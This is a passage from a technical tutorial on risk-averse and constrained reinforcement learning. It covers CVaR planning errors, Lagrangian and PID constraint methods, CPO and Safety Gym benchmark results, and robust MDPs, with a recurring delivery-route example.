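For the last step, Lim and Malik describe a procedure that alternates between finding the best policy for s and setting s to the α-quantile of that policy's return, but it can stop at a suboptimal value. If it starts at s = 7, the planner chooses route B, which has no shortfall. The lower 50 percent quantile of the total is then 7 again, so the procedure stops at a value of 7. Searching over a range of targets avoids this problem.

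The main drawback is that the new state can take many values. Without discounting, 100 trips on the two routes can produce at most 5,151 different totals. With discounting, the order of the rewards also matters, so almost every sequence of outcomes gives a different total. According to the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), planning with an augmented state typically needs more computation. The same approach works for other objectives. For example, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds a running target to the state to optimise VaR.

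Mean-variance planning stays hard even with this extra information. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy reaches a given mean without exceeding a given variance, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The proof uses an MDP in which a run ends immediately with a return of 0 half the time. Otherwise, the agent passes through a series of states and must either gain or lose a set amount in each. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel. Finding such a policy means dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-hard problem.

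The problem is easier in practice if the policy can use the running total of rewards, because Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give algorithms for this case that are fast when the rewards are small whole numbers. The problem remains hard, even with small numbers, for policies that see only the time and the original state.

Even the best mean-variance policy may be undesirable. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that an agent with unexpectedly large early gains may deliberately seek losses to keep the variance down. With λ = 0.02, the coin that pays 0 or 100 scores 50 − 0.02 × 2,500 = 0. If the company throws away 20 whenever it receives 100, the score rises to 40 − 0.02 × 1,600 = 8.

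### An error in a popular shortcut

A CVaR planner can also track the risk level instead of the running total. In the coin example, the level starts at 50 percent. After a payment of 0 it rises to 100 percent, because every remaining outcome is in the tail, so the planner should then maximise the mean. After a payment of 100 it falls to 0. The risk level always lies between 0 and 100 percent, so it is easier to divide into a grid than a total that can be any size.

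In general, the way the tail divides between the next states isn't known in advance. For a fixed policy, the planner can find it by choosing the division that gives the lowest score, and the result is the correct CVaR. In 2015 Chow and colleagues used the same calculation to choose the policy too. Many later papers built on their algorithm, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

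Hau and colleagues showed that the extension is wrong. Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and a risk level of 50 percent. In one state, the return is always 10. In the other, a safe action returns 0 and a risky one returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

If the agent plays safe, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it takes the risk, the worst half contains all the losses of 50 and some of the returns of 10, so the CVaR is −14. The correct answer is therefore 0, but the algorithm outputs 4.

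The error comes from the order of the choices. A real agent has to commit to an action first, and that action determines the worst half of the outcomes. The algorithm first fixes how the tail is divided between the states and then picks the best action for that division. This order can raise the score but never lower it, and a finer grid doesn't fix the error. At the division the algorithm selects, the two actions tie in the second state, so a planner that breaks the tie the wrong way would choose a policy worth −14 and report a value of 4.

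Methods that track the running total are unaffected, and Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition works for VaR. But they show that a published decomposition for EVaR fails even when the policy is fixed.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the cause of the failures. They proved that the value the algorithm assigns to a policy is never lower than the policy's true CVaR, so any error is optimistic, which is the dangerous direction for a safety method. They also constructed an MDP in which no single policy that tracks the risk level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

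The result for fixed policies still holds, but only for policies whose actions don't depend on how the tail is divided. The gap can appear when a policy reacts to the current risk level, because its actions then depend on that division.

### Entropic policies as approximations

Entropic risk is easy to optimise but hard to interpret, while VaR and CVaR are the reverse. Marthe and colleagues combine them by computing the best entropic policy for every value of the risk parameter β, then choosing the one with the best CVaR, VaR or threshold probability.

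This is feasible because small changes in β usually leave the best policy unchanged. The two-route example has only two policies to compare, and route A is best for β below 0.0075 while route B is best above it. The algorithm finds the values of β at which the best policy switches and skips intervals where it can prove the best policy stays the same.

Marthe and colleagues tested the method on a small inventory problem. A shop with room for 10 items decides how many to order in each of 10 periods, and between 0 and 10 customers arrive per period, 5 on average. The search produced 20 different policies. The table gives the chance that the total return is no more than a quarter of the best achievable mean, and the 5 percent CVaR.

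| Method | Low-return runs per million | 5 percent CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 20 entropic policies | 12.6 | 32.54 |
| Policy with the best entropic bound | 23.3 | 32.28 |
| Maximising the mean | 111 | 31.45 |
| Nested risk | 1,540 | 30.00 |
| Optimum using the running total | 0.63 | Not given |

Very low returns are about nine times rarer under the method than under the policy that maximises the mean, but they are a further twenty times rarer under the true optimum. The gain in CVaR is only about 3.5 percent. The nested policy does worse on both measures than ignoring risk, which is strong evidence against using nested risk as a substitute for static risk, at least in this problem.

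All of these policies come from a known model of a small problem, and an agent that had to learn the probabilities would face further difficulties. Marthe and colleagues expect the gap to the optimum to be smaller when rewards are rare, because the running total then carries less information.

### Learning from sampled returns

Policy gradient methods run the current policy many times and adjust its parameters to improve the score of complete runs, without using the Bellman equation. For CVaR, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula implies that only runs that score below the VaR affect the update, each in proportion to how far below it scores. The update makes the actions in those runs less likely.

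The method scores complete runs, so it avoids the error in the coin example. If the company takes route A with probability q after a 0, its 50 percent CVaR is 7 + 0.5q, so the gradient points towards route A. But the method uses data inefficiently. If a policy that picks each of the two routes half the time is being trained to maximise the 10 percent CVaR, only the trips that crash, about 25 in 1,000, contribute to the update. In larger problems, the search may also stop at a policy that no small change can improve, even if a much better one exists.

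In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent estimates the distribution of returns for each state and action. Many versions represent this distribution by N quantiles, which the agent updates after each step using the reward and the estimated distribution at the next state.

For a fixed policy, this works reasonably well. Marthe and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated CVaR is at most H²D/(2αN), where H is the number of steps, D is the range of a single reward, α is the CVaR level and N is the number of quantiles. They tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps with rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 quantiles. For the 10 percent CVaR, the bound is 24.5 on a scale from 0 to 70, which is too loose to be useful. The measured errors grew at the predicted rate but were several times smaller than the bound.

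Choosing actions is harder. The usual rule picks, in each state, the action whose estimated return distribution has the best CVaR. Lim and Malik proved that this rule can produce a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. The numbers below satisfy the conditions of their examples.

A gamble has up to two draws, each paying 1 with probability 0.4. The second draw happens only if the first fails. The chance of ending with nothing is 0.36, so the 50 percent CVaR of the whole gamble is 0.28. The agent can also take a guaranteed payoff of 0.1.

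If the agent has to choose before the first draw, under the usual rule it compares 0.28 with 0.1 and gambles. The nested optimum is to take the 0.1, because the worst half of each draw contains only failures. If the agent chooses after a failed first draw, under the usual rule it compares 0 with 0.1 and takes the certain payment. The overall 50 percent CVaR is then 0.1, although continuing to gamble would have given 0.28. The optimal policy in this second case doesn't need memory, so missing information doesn't explain the failure.

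Lim and Malik's remedy is to keep track of a target during each run and choose the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it, as Bäuerle and Ott do. They proved that the correct distribution is a fixed point of their update under certain conditions, including that the optimal policy depends only on the current state. They did not prove that learning converges to that distribution.

Their experiments are encouraging but small. In a synthetic task, the agent chooses three times between a riskier reward (mean 1, standard deviation 1) and a safer one (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4). At levels above about 63 percent, the riskier action is best all three times, but an agent following the usual rule takes the safer one in the last step at every level below 83 percent. The new method did better at all the levels they tested.

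They also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options. They built a simulator from the 2005 to 2015 prices of ten large American companies and tested the agents on prices from 2016 to 2019. The new method again had the better CVaR, especially at low risk levels. In the video game Asterix, after 30 million training steps, the usual rule had a lower 25 percent CVaR than an agent that ignored risk, while the new method did better than both. The game results come from only three training runs per method, and longer training could change the ranking.

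More recently, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combined the running total with full return distributions and identified the objectives for which value iteration then works. These include CVaR, many expected utilities, and some objectives that classic dynamic programming cannot handle even with the running total. With discounting, however, the method works only if rescaling the total by the discount factor does not change how the objective ranks policies. They also built a deep learning agent on the same principles, for expected utilities only, and tested it in grid worlds and the video game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on the starting total it was given.

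None of these methods can account for an outcome that is missing from the data. Suppose the company estimates route A's returns from twenty trips. There is a 36 percent chance that none of the trips ended in a crash, in which case every return in the data is 10. The mean, the CVaR at any level, the entropic risk at any β and the worst outcome are then all 10, so the company would choose route A whichever one it used.

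Even when some trips crash, estimates of objectives that emphasise the tail depend on very few trips. With β = 0.1, crashes make up 5 percent of trips on route A but contribute 89 percent of the average inside the entropic formula, so a few more or fewer crashes can change the estimate considerably. *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, 2026) derives bounds on this sampling error for entropic risk, including bounds that hold for a range of β at once.

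## Separate limits on cost and harm

Risk measures combine the income from deliveries and the harm from crashes in one score. The delivery company could instead keep them separate and earn as much as it can while limiting crashes to 2 percent of trips. It has to choose that limit, but it no longer has to decide how many successful deliveries make up for a crash.

### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost signals alongside the reward. Each cost c(s, a) is a number, like the reward, and has its own limit d. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard problem, which comes from Altman's 1999 book:

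maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) and C(π) are the expected discounted totals of the rewards and costs, respectively, under policy π. If there are several costs, each has its own inequality.

In the two-route example, a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so a trip's expected cost is its crash probability, which is limited to 0.02. If the company takes route A on a fraction q of trips, it crashes with probability 0.05q and earns 7 + 0.5q on average. The limit allows q to be at most 0.4, which rules out always taking route A. The best policy picks route A at random on 40 percent of trips and earns 7.2 on average, compared with 7 for always taking route B.

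An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may not. A single constraint can make randomness necessary, as the example shows, although Kushwaha and colleagues link this need to having several constraints.

### Planning with a linear program

*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) rules out ordinary dynamic programming for constrained problems because the best policy may have to randomise. A more basic obstacle to working backwards is that the cost an action is allowed to incur in one state depends on how much of the limit the policy uses in the others.

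The standard alternative is to plan how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The occupancy measure of a policy is

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected total reward is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and the expected total cost is Σ x(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in x.

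Not every table of numbers x describes a possible policy, because the visits have to add up. The agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere else, and each arrival comes one step later, so it counts γ times as much. For every state s, this gives

Σ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where the first sum runs over the actions in s, the second runs over all previous states and actions, and ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The planner maximises the total reward subject to these equations, the cost limit and x ≥ 0. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when there are not too many states and actions.

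The planner turns the solution into a policy by dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In the two-route example, the program maximises 7.5x(A) + 7x(B) subject to x(A) + x(B) = 1 and 0.05x(A) ≤ 0.02. The solution is x(A) = 0.4 and x(B) = 0.6.

Policies with memory can't improve on this solution. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites the proof that any policy has the same occupancy measure as some randomised policy that depends only on the current state. With a single cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. This is because a linear program has an optimal solution with no more positive entries than it has equations and limits. Each visited state contributes one equation and needs at least one positive entry, so the single limit allows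 at most one extra entry.

Many authors multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1. The cost limit must then be multiplied by 1 − γ too. Kushwaha and colleagues rescale the measure but not the limit, so a reader who copied their program with γ = 0.99 would allow 100 times the intended cost.

The best policy also depends more on the starting distribution ρ than in an ordinary MDP, where one policy is best from every starting state. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how much the optimum depends on ρ. Suppose half the vans start from a depot where only route B is open. The other half can then take route A 80 percent of the time, and the company as a whole still crashes on 2 percent of trips. But drivers at the second depot face a crash rate of 4 percent, and the limit doesn't protect them because it applies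 only to the company-wide average.

### Whether a penalty can replace a limit

A simpler idea is to subtract a penalty of λ times the crash probability from the reward, on top of the −40 that a crash already returns. Route A then scores 7.5 − 0.05λ and route B scores 7, so they tie at λ = 10. If λ is below 10, the best policy always takes route A and breaks the limit. If λ is above 10, the best policy always takes route B and earns 0.2 less per trip than the limit allows. At exactly 10, every mixture of the routes scores 7, including always taking route A, so no value of λ singles out the policy that takes route A 40 percent of the time.

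This difference can be small in larger problems. With thousands of deterministic policies to choose from, there may be a penalty at which the best one comes very close to the limit. Finding that penalty is the harder problem in practice.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Small changes in the penalty can greatly change what the agent learns. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot spent a great deal of time outside that area, and with a coefficient of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn reward.

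Penalties are still the better choice when the designer knows how bad the harm is. A 2 percent limit on crashes treats a crash rate of 2 percent as no worse than zero, so the best policy will crash that often whenever that increases reward. Ray and colleagues defend this, arguing that beyond some point a system generally gets no meaningfully safer. That is plausible for the load on a motor but much less so for crashes, since avoiding one more is worth about as much as avoiding the first.

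### Learning the price

The linear program needs the transition probabilities. Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, learn from experience instead, and adjust the price λ as they go:

1. Start with some price λ, often 0.
2. Run the current policy and estimate its expected reward and cost.
3. Improve the policy as usual, but with the reward r − λc.
4. Raise λ if the cost was above the limit and lower it if the cost was below, by setting λ to λ + α(C − d), or to 0 if that is negative. The step size α controls how fast the price moves.
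5. Repeat from step 2.

In constrained optimisation, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the company uses α = 10 and switches fully to the better route in step 3. Each round on route A has a cost of 0.05, so it raises the price by 0.3. Each round on route B lowers the price by 0.2. Starting from a price of 0, the company takes route A for the first 34 rounds. After that, the price stays near 10 and the company switches between the routes, taking route A in about 40 percent of rounds.

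The average over the later rounds is therefore exactly the right mixture, but no round uses it. The final policy either always takes route A, and crashes two and a half times as often as the limit allows, or always takes route B.

The theory behind the method explains this result. Adding λd to the best penalized score gives 7.5 at λ = 0, 7.2 at λ = 10 and 7.4 at λ = 20. The lowest value, 7.2, equals the best return within the limit. This equality, called strong duality, holds for any finite constrained MDP that has a policy within the limit, because the problem can be written as a linear program. It guarantees that some λ gives the correct value, but a policy that is best at that λ may still break the limit, as always taking route A does at λ = 10.

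One remedy is to save the policies from all the rounds and pick one at random for each trip. For neural networks, this means storing many networks, and averaging their weights is not a substitute. In theorems about the average, a very safe round can also cancel out a dangerous one. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) bounds the total violation without this cancellation, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know.

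The best price also measures how much the limit reduces the reward. For example, relaxing the company's limit from 2 to 3 percent would raise the average return by 0.1, from 7.2 to 7.3.

### Why the price oscillates

Learning algorithms change the policy gradually, so they don't jump between routes, but they can still oscillate around the right policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain why in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalized, adds up past violations, so it rises as long as the cost is above the limit. When the cost has fallen to the limit, the multiplier is at its peak, and it pushes the policy to become too cautious. The multiplier then falls, and the cycle repeats.

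The two-route example is a particularly bad case. Suppose the company changes q at a rate of 0.5 − 0.05λ, the slope of the penalised score, while λ changes at a rate of α(0.05q − 0.02). The solution then circles around q = 0.4 and λ = 10 without ever settling. In the analysis by Stooke and colleagues, curvature in the reward and the cost damps the oscillations, but here both are straight lines.

They borrow a remedy from control engineering, adding one term to the penalty weight that is proportional to the current violation and another that reacts when the cost is rising. The result is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. The proportional term damps the oscillation, so in the two-route example q would settle at 0.4 and the final policy would be the right one.

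Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most of their simulated robot tasks with the ordinary method. Adding the proportional term removed most of it at moderate step sizes and kept returns high. A very large step size also stopped the oscillation, but it made the penalty weight jump between extremes and lowered returns.

Even with damping, policies can still violate the limit during training. The usual convergence proofs require the penalty weight to change more slowly than the policy, so a learner can produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases.

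### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit, including the ones before the last. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization or CPO, doesn't carry a price over from one round to the next. In each round, it does the following:

1. Run the current policy and collect data.
2. Estimate how a small change to the policy would affect its expected reward and cost.
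3. Find the change that raises the reward most, provided that the estimated cost stays within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one. The price comes from solving this small problem afresh.
4. If no nearby policy meets the limit, ignore the reward and reduce the cost.
5. Shrink the step until the estimates from the data satisfy the conditions.

The estimates in step 2 assume that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error with a trust-region argument, which relies on the two policies being similar. If step 3 has a solution and the algorithm finds it exactly, then the expected cost of the new policy is at most

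d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest average difference allowed between the two policies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one.

For a single trip, γ is effectively 0 because no later states exist, so the extra term disappears. If the company starts by taking route A one time in ten and knows the crash rate, CPO raises q step by step to 0.4 without ever breaking the limit.

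The bound is weak in longer problems. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, which makes the extra term about 5,600ε. Their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total can never exceed 200, so with a limit of 10 the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.034. The bound also assumes exact expectations, whereas the algorithm uses samples and linear approximations.

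Despite this, CPO did well in the original experiments. It kept the simulated robots' cost close to the limit, and almost exactly on it in the two simplest tasks. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one task, its penalty weight had settled at a low value before the robot learned to run, and the cost then rose faster than the weight could.

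### Results on Safety Gym

Two years later, a larger test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Each step with unsafe contact adds 1 to the run's cost, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per run of 1,000 steps. They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, two standard methods for training neural network policies. The table shows averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that ordinary PPO, which ignores the costs, equals 1.

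| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that had given CPO an extra margin of safety in the original experiments. The comparison is credible partly because Achiam co-wrote both papers and had little reason to favour the competing method.

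The Lagrangian methods gave up much of their return to be safer. With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 0.0, so it had learned to avoid hazards but not to do anything useful. CPO had an average return of 0.552 with the same robot, but its excess cost was 1.065, slightly higher than PPO's.

The last column matters most to anyone training a robot outside a simulator. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting it because it counts every unsafe step the agent took. But according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many benchmark studies judge algorithms only by the return and cost of the final policy. Even perfect compliance would involve a lot of harm, because a robot that trained for 10 million steps exactly at the limit would take 250,000 unsafe steps.

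### Results in 2026

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent comparison in *CRAX*. They built eight simulated tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, and trained each method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds. They call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each method was safe, and how often it had the highest return among the safe methods across all 24 combinations of task and level.

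| Method | How it handles cost | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 88 | 38 | 25 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian | 88 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian with PID control | 100 | 50 | 88 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 38 | 25 | 12 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 62 | 75 | 75 | 8 |
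| FOCOPS | Limits cost and the size of policy changes | 75 | 88 | 88 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 75 | 62 | 38 | 3 |

The fixed penalty did about as well as the Lagrangian method on the easiest level and far worse on the others, which is good evidence that one penalty doesn't carry over well from task to task. The ordinary Lagrangian method was the most reliably safe, but it rarely earned the most reward. P3O won most often but was unsafe in about 30 percent of cases.

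Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training for four of the methods on level 1. On two of the eight tasks, no method broke the limit. On most of the others, P3O had the largest violations, although it also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. All four methods obeyed that limit by the end of training, but only FOCOPS obeyed it throughout. Adding PID control to the Lagrangian method reduced violations on every task where either version had any.

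These measurements come from test runs of the policy at each stage and include only the cost above the limit, so they leave out much of the harm that Ray and colleagues wanted to count.

Rankings by return are less certain than rankings by safety. Changing one general PPO setting raised the return of three methods on a box-pushing task from around 30 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS, the previous leader. With three seeds, as in the Safety Gym study, the typical margin of error on a single task was about 40 percent of the mean, although averages over 18 tasks are more reliable. When the robots had to learn from camera images, every method, including the one that ignores cost, failed on five of the eight tasks.

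### What a limit on the average allows

All these results concern average cost, and a policy can meet a limit on the average while occasionally causing serious harm. In Safety Gym, a robot that makes no unsafe steps in 39 runs and 1,000 in the fortieth has an average cost of 25. The cost signal also gives every unsafe contact the same weight, so bumping a vase counts as much as hitting a moving object.

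The limit also doesn't control how crashes cluster. Suppose the company plans 100 trips. It could choose a route at random for each trip, with a 40 percent chance of route A, or choose once with the same odds and keep to that route. Both plans average two crashes and earn 7.2 a trip, and they have the same occupancy measure, so they are the same solution to the linear program. But the chance of five or more crashes is about 5 percent under the first plan and 23 percent under the second.

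A chance constraint addresses this by limiting the probability that the total cost of a run reaches some level. If the company allows at most a 10 percent chance of five or more crashes, only the first plan qualifies. To plan with this constraint, the company can add the number of crashes so far to the state and assign a cost of 1 at the end if the total reaches five. The problem is then an ordinary constrained MDP again, but with more states. Like VaR, a chance constraint ignores how far a bad run goes past the level. Limiting the CVaR of the cost takes this into account.

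For a single trip, a chance constraint on crashing is the same as the original 2 percent limit, so it still allows the driver on route A to face a 5 percent risk.

The strictest option is a constraint that must hold at every step of every run. Kushwaha and colleagues say this is appropriate for limits such as the maximum force on a robot's joints, because exceeding it once can permanently damage the hardware. If the company requires that no van ever crashes, it has to take route B and earn 7.

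A weaker version limits the expected cost separately in each state, so that safe behaviour in one state can't offset danger in another. Each state then needs its own penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier), which a neural network has to estimate in large problems. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that estimating the weights this way makes the oscillation worse, and that the network can wrongly penalise safe states near hazards. The paper proposes a remedy that includes an extra quadratic penalty, which responds immediately to violations.

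A designer can also write a hard constraint as an ordinary one by setting the limit to zero, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they practically never occur. But this works badly with the Lagrangian update because the measured cost is never below zero. The Lagrange multiplier can therefore rise but never fall, and one false alarm makes the agent permanently more cautious. Also, no number of crash-free trips can prove that the crash rate is exactly zero.

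For these reasons, designers often enforce hard constraints with a separate safety filter of the kind Bista describes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested such filters on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and found that they could greatly reduce or even eliminate violations during training while matching or exceeding the performance of the constrained methods.

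## Planning for the worst of several possible models

A limit on crashes protects drivers only if the company has the crash rate right. Suppose it assumes a crash rate of 5 percent on route A and uses that route for 40 percent of trips, to keep crashes to 2 percent of all trips. If the true rate is 8 percent, vans crash on 3.2 percent of all trips. A risk measure calculated from the wrong rate is wrong too. A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible models and evaluates each policy under the model in which it does worst.

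### A game against nature

The robust planning problem is

maximise over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

R(π, P) is the expected discounted return of policy π when the transition probabilities are P. The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every P that the planner wants protection against. The planner knows the rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces this worst-case planning problem to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The field became active after 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published dynamic programming methods for an important class of uncertainty sets.

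Researchers often describe the problem as a game. The company commits to a policy, and then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the model in 𝒫 that gives this policy the lowest average return. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) compare this to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the policy randomises, nature knows the probabilities but not which action the company will draw. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls this convention "nature first", and it matters a great deal for some sets of models.

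In the two-route example, suppose the crash rate may lie anywhere from 0.03 to 0.10. In the worst case it is 0.10, and route A is worth 10 − 50 × 0.10 = 5. Route B is still worth 7, so the company takes route B. Only the upper end of the range affects this choice, and the company would take route A if that end were below 0.06.

A robust planner isn't necessarily cautious about crashes, because it guards against a wrong model but still judges a route by its average result under each model. If the company knew the crash rate was between 0.03 and 0.05, route A would be worth at least 7.5, and the robust planner would choose it even though it might crash one time in twenty.

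### The robust Bellman equation

If nature can choose the probabilities separately for every state and action, the robust version of the Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the plausible probabilities for the next state after action a in state s. The reward now depends on the next state. The ordinary equation used r(s, a), which averages over outcomes in advance and would therefore hide the uncertainty about the crash rate.

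The update is still a contraction. The proof is the same as for an ordinary MDP, with one extra step showing that taking the minimum over nature's choices cannot widen the gap between two value estimates, for the same reason that taking the maximum over actions cannot. The robust equation therefore also has exactly one solution.

This argument needs no special structure in 𝒫, and Grand-Clément proves the contraction property for any compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its boundary. But the equation minimises separately in each state, so its unique solution is the true worst-case value only if a single model in 𝒫 achieves all those minima at once. The rectangularity assumption ensures that such a model exists.

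If we fix the company's policy, finding the worst model becomes a planning problem for nature. In each state, nature selects transition probabilities, which affect the immediate reward and the next state. If its options in one state don't depend on its selections elsewhere, this is an ordinary MDP in which nature's actions are probability distributions and its rewards are the company's losses. Any of the usual planning methods can then find the worst model.

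Robust value iteration works as follows:

1. Start with any values v.
2. For each state and action, find the probabilities in 𝒫(s, a) that give the lowest expected reward plus discounted next value.
3. Set the new value of each state to the highest of these results.
4. Repeat until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ). Every value is then within ε of the solution.

As in ordinary value iteration, k rounds multiply the error by at most γᵏ. If the company chooses a route every day with γ = 0.95 and a crash rate between 0.03 and 0.10, the value starts at 0, rises to 7, 13.65 and 19.97 in the first three rounds, and converges to 140. Grand-Clément's bound shows that 145 rounds are enough for an error of ε = 0.1. The worst-case value of the policy that looks best at that point may still be up to 2εγ/(1 − γ) = 3.8 below the optimum, although in this simple case the policy is exactly optimal.

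### Finding the worst probabilities

The second step of the algorithm contains its own optimisation problem, which is easy to solve for two common kinds of set. Suppose a trip can end on time, late or in a crash, with returns of 10, 4 and −40. The company estimates the probabilities as 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which give an average return of 6.6.

An interval set gives each probability its own range. Suppose each may be off by up to 0.04. Nature first gives the outcomes their lowest allowed probabilities of 0.76, 0.11 and 0.01. It then assigns the remaining 0.12, starting with the worst outcome. The crash gets 0.08, which brings it to its maximum of 0.09, and the late arrival gets the other 0.04. The probabilities are now 0.76, 0.15 and 0.09, with an average of 4.6.

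An L1 set instead limits the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With a limit of 0.1, up to 0.05 can move from some outcomes to others. In the worst case, all of it moves from the best outcome to the worst, so the crash probability rises to 0.10 and the average falls to 4.1.

In longer problems, nature ranks the possible next states by reward plus discounted value. This ranking can change from round to round, so the planner has to repeat the calculation each time.

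A general solver can treat the minimisation as a linear program, but this is slow. Petrik timed one update for an inventory problem with 200 states and actions. The ordinary update, which ignores uncertainty, took 0.04 seconds. With a general solver, the robust update took 1.1 minutes when the worst case was found separately for each action, and 16.7 minutes when an L1 limit covered all the actions in a state together. Specialised algorithms cut these times to 0.6 and 0.7 seconds, still at least 15 times as long as the ordinary update.

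### Rectangular and coupled sets

A set of models is (s, a)-rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for every other pair. It is s-rectangular if the probabilities can vary independently from state to state, although those for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. In a coupled set, the probabilities in different states depend on each other.

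A set of models is s-rectangular if combining any two of its models state by state always produces another model in the set. The combined model uses the first model's probabilities in some states and the second's in the rest.

For example, the L1 limit could apply to each state and action, to each state, or to the whole model. One reason to use a single limit for the whole model is that large errors in a few places are more plausible than large errors everywhere at once. But a single limit couples the states, because the more one state's probabilities change, the less another's can.

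Suppose a trip has two legs. The van fails on the first with probability t and on the second with probability 0.1 − t, and all the company knows is that t is between 0 and 0.1. The chance of completing the trip is

(1 − t)(0.9 + t) = 0.9 + 0.1t − t².

This is 0.90 at t = 0 and t = 0.1 and slightly higher in between, so the true worst chance of success is 0.90.

The Bellman update works backwards and gives a different answer. The worst case for the second leg is t = 0, which gives a 0.9 chance of success. The worst case for the first leg is t = 0.1, which also gives 0.9, so the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But t cannot have both values at once. In effect, the update has replaced the real set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, in which each leg can have any failure probability up to 0.1, regardless of the other leg's.

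This error can change a decision. If a completed trip returns 10 and a failure returns −40, the two-leg route is worth at least 5, but the rectangular calculation puts it at 0.5. A company using that calculation would wrongly choose an alternative that always returns 3.

The rectangular value, 0.81, is still a valid lower bound on the chance of success, because enlarging a set cannot raise the minimum. A planner with a coupled set can use the larger rectangular set to get a guarantee, though a somewhat pessimistic one.

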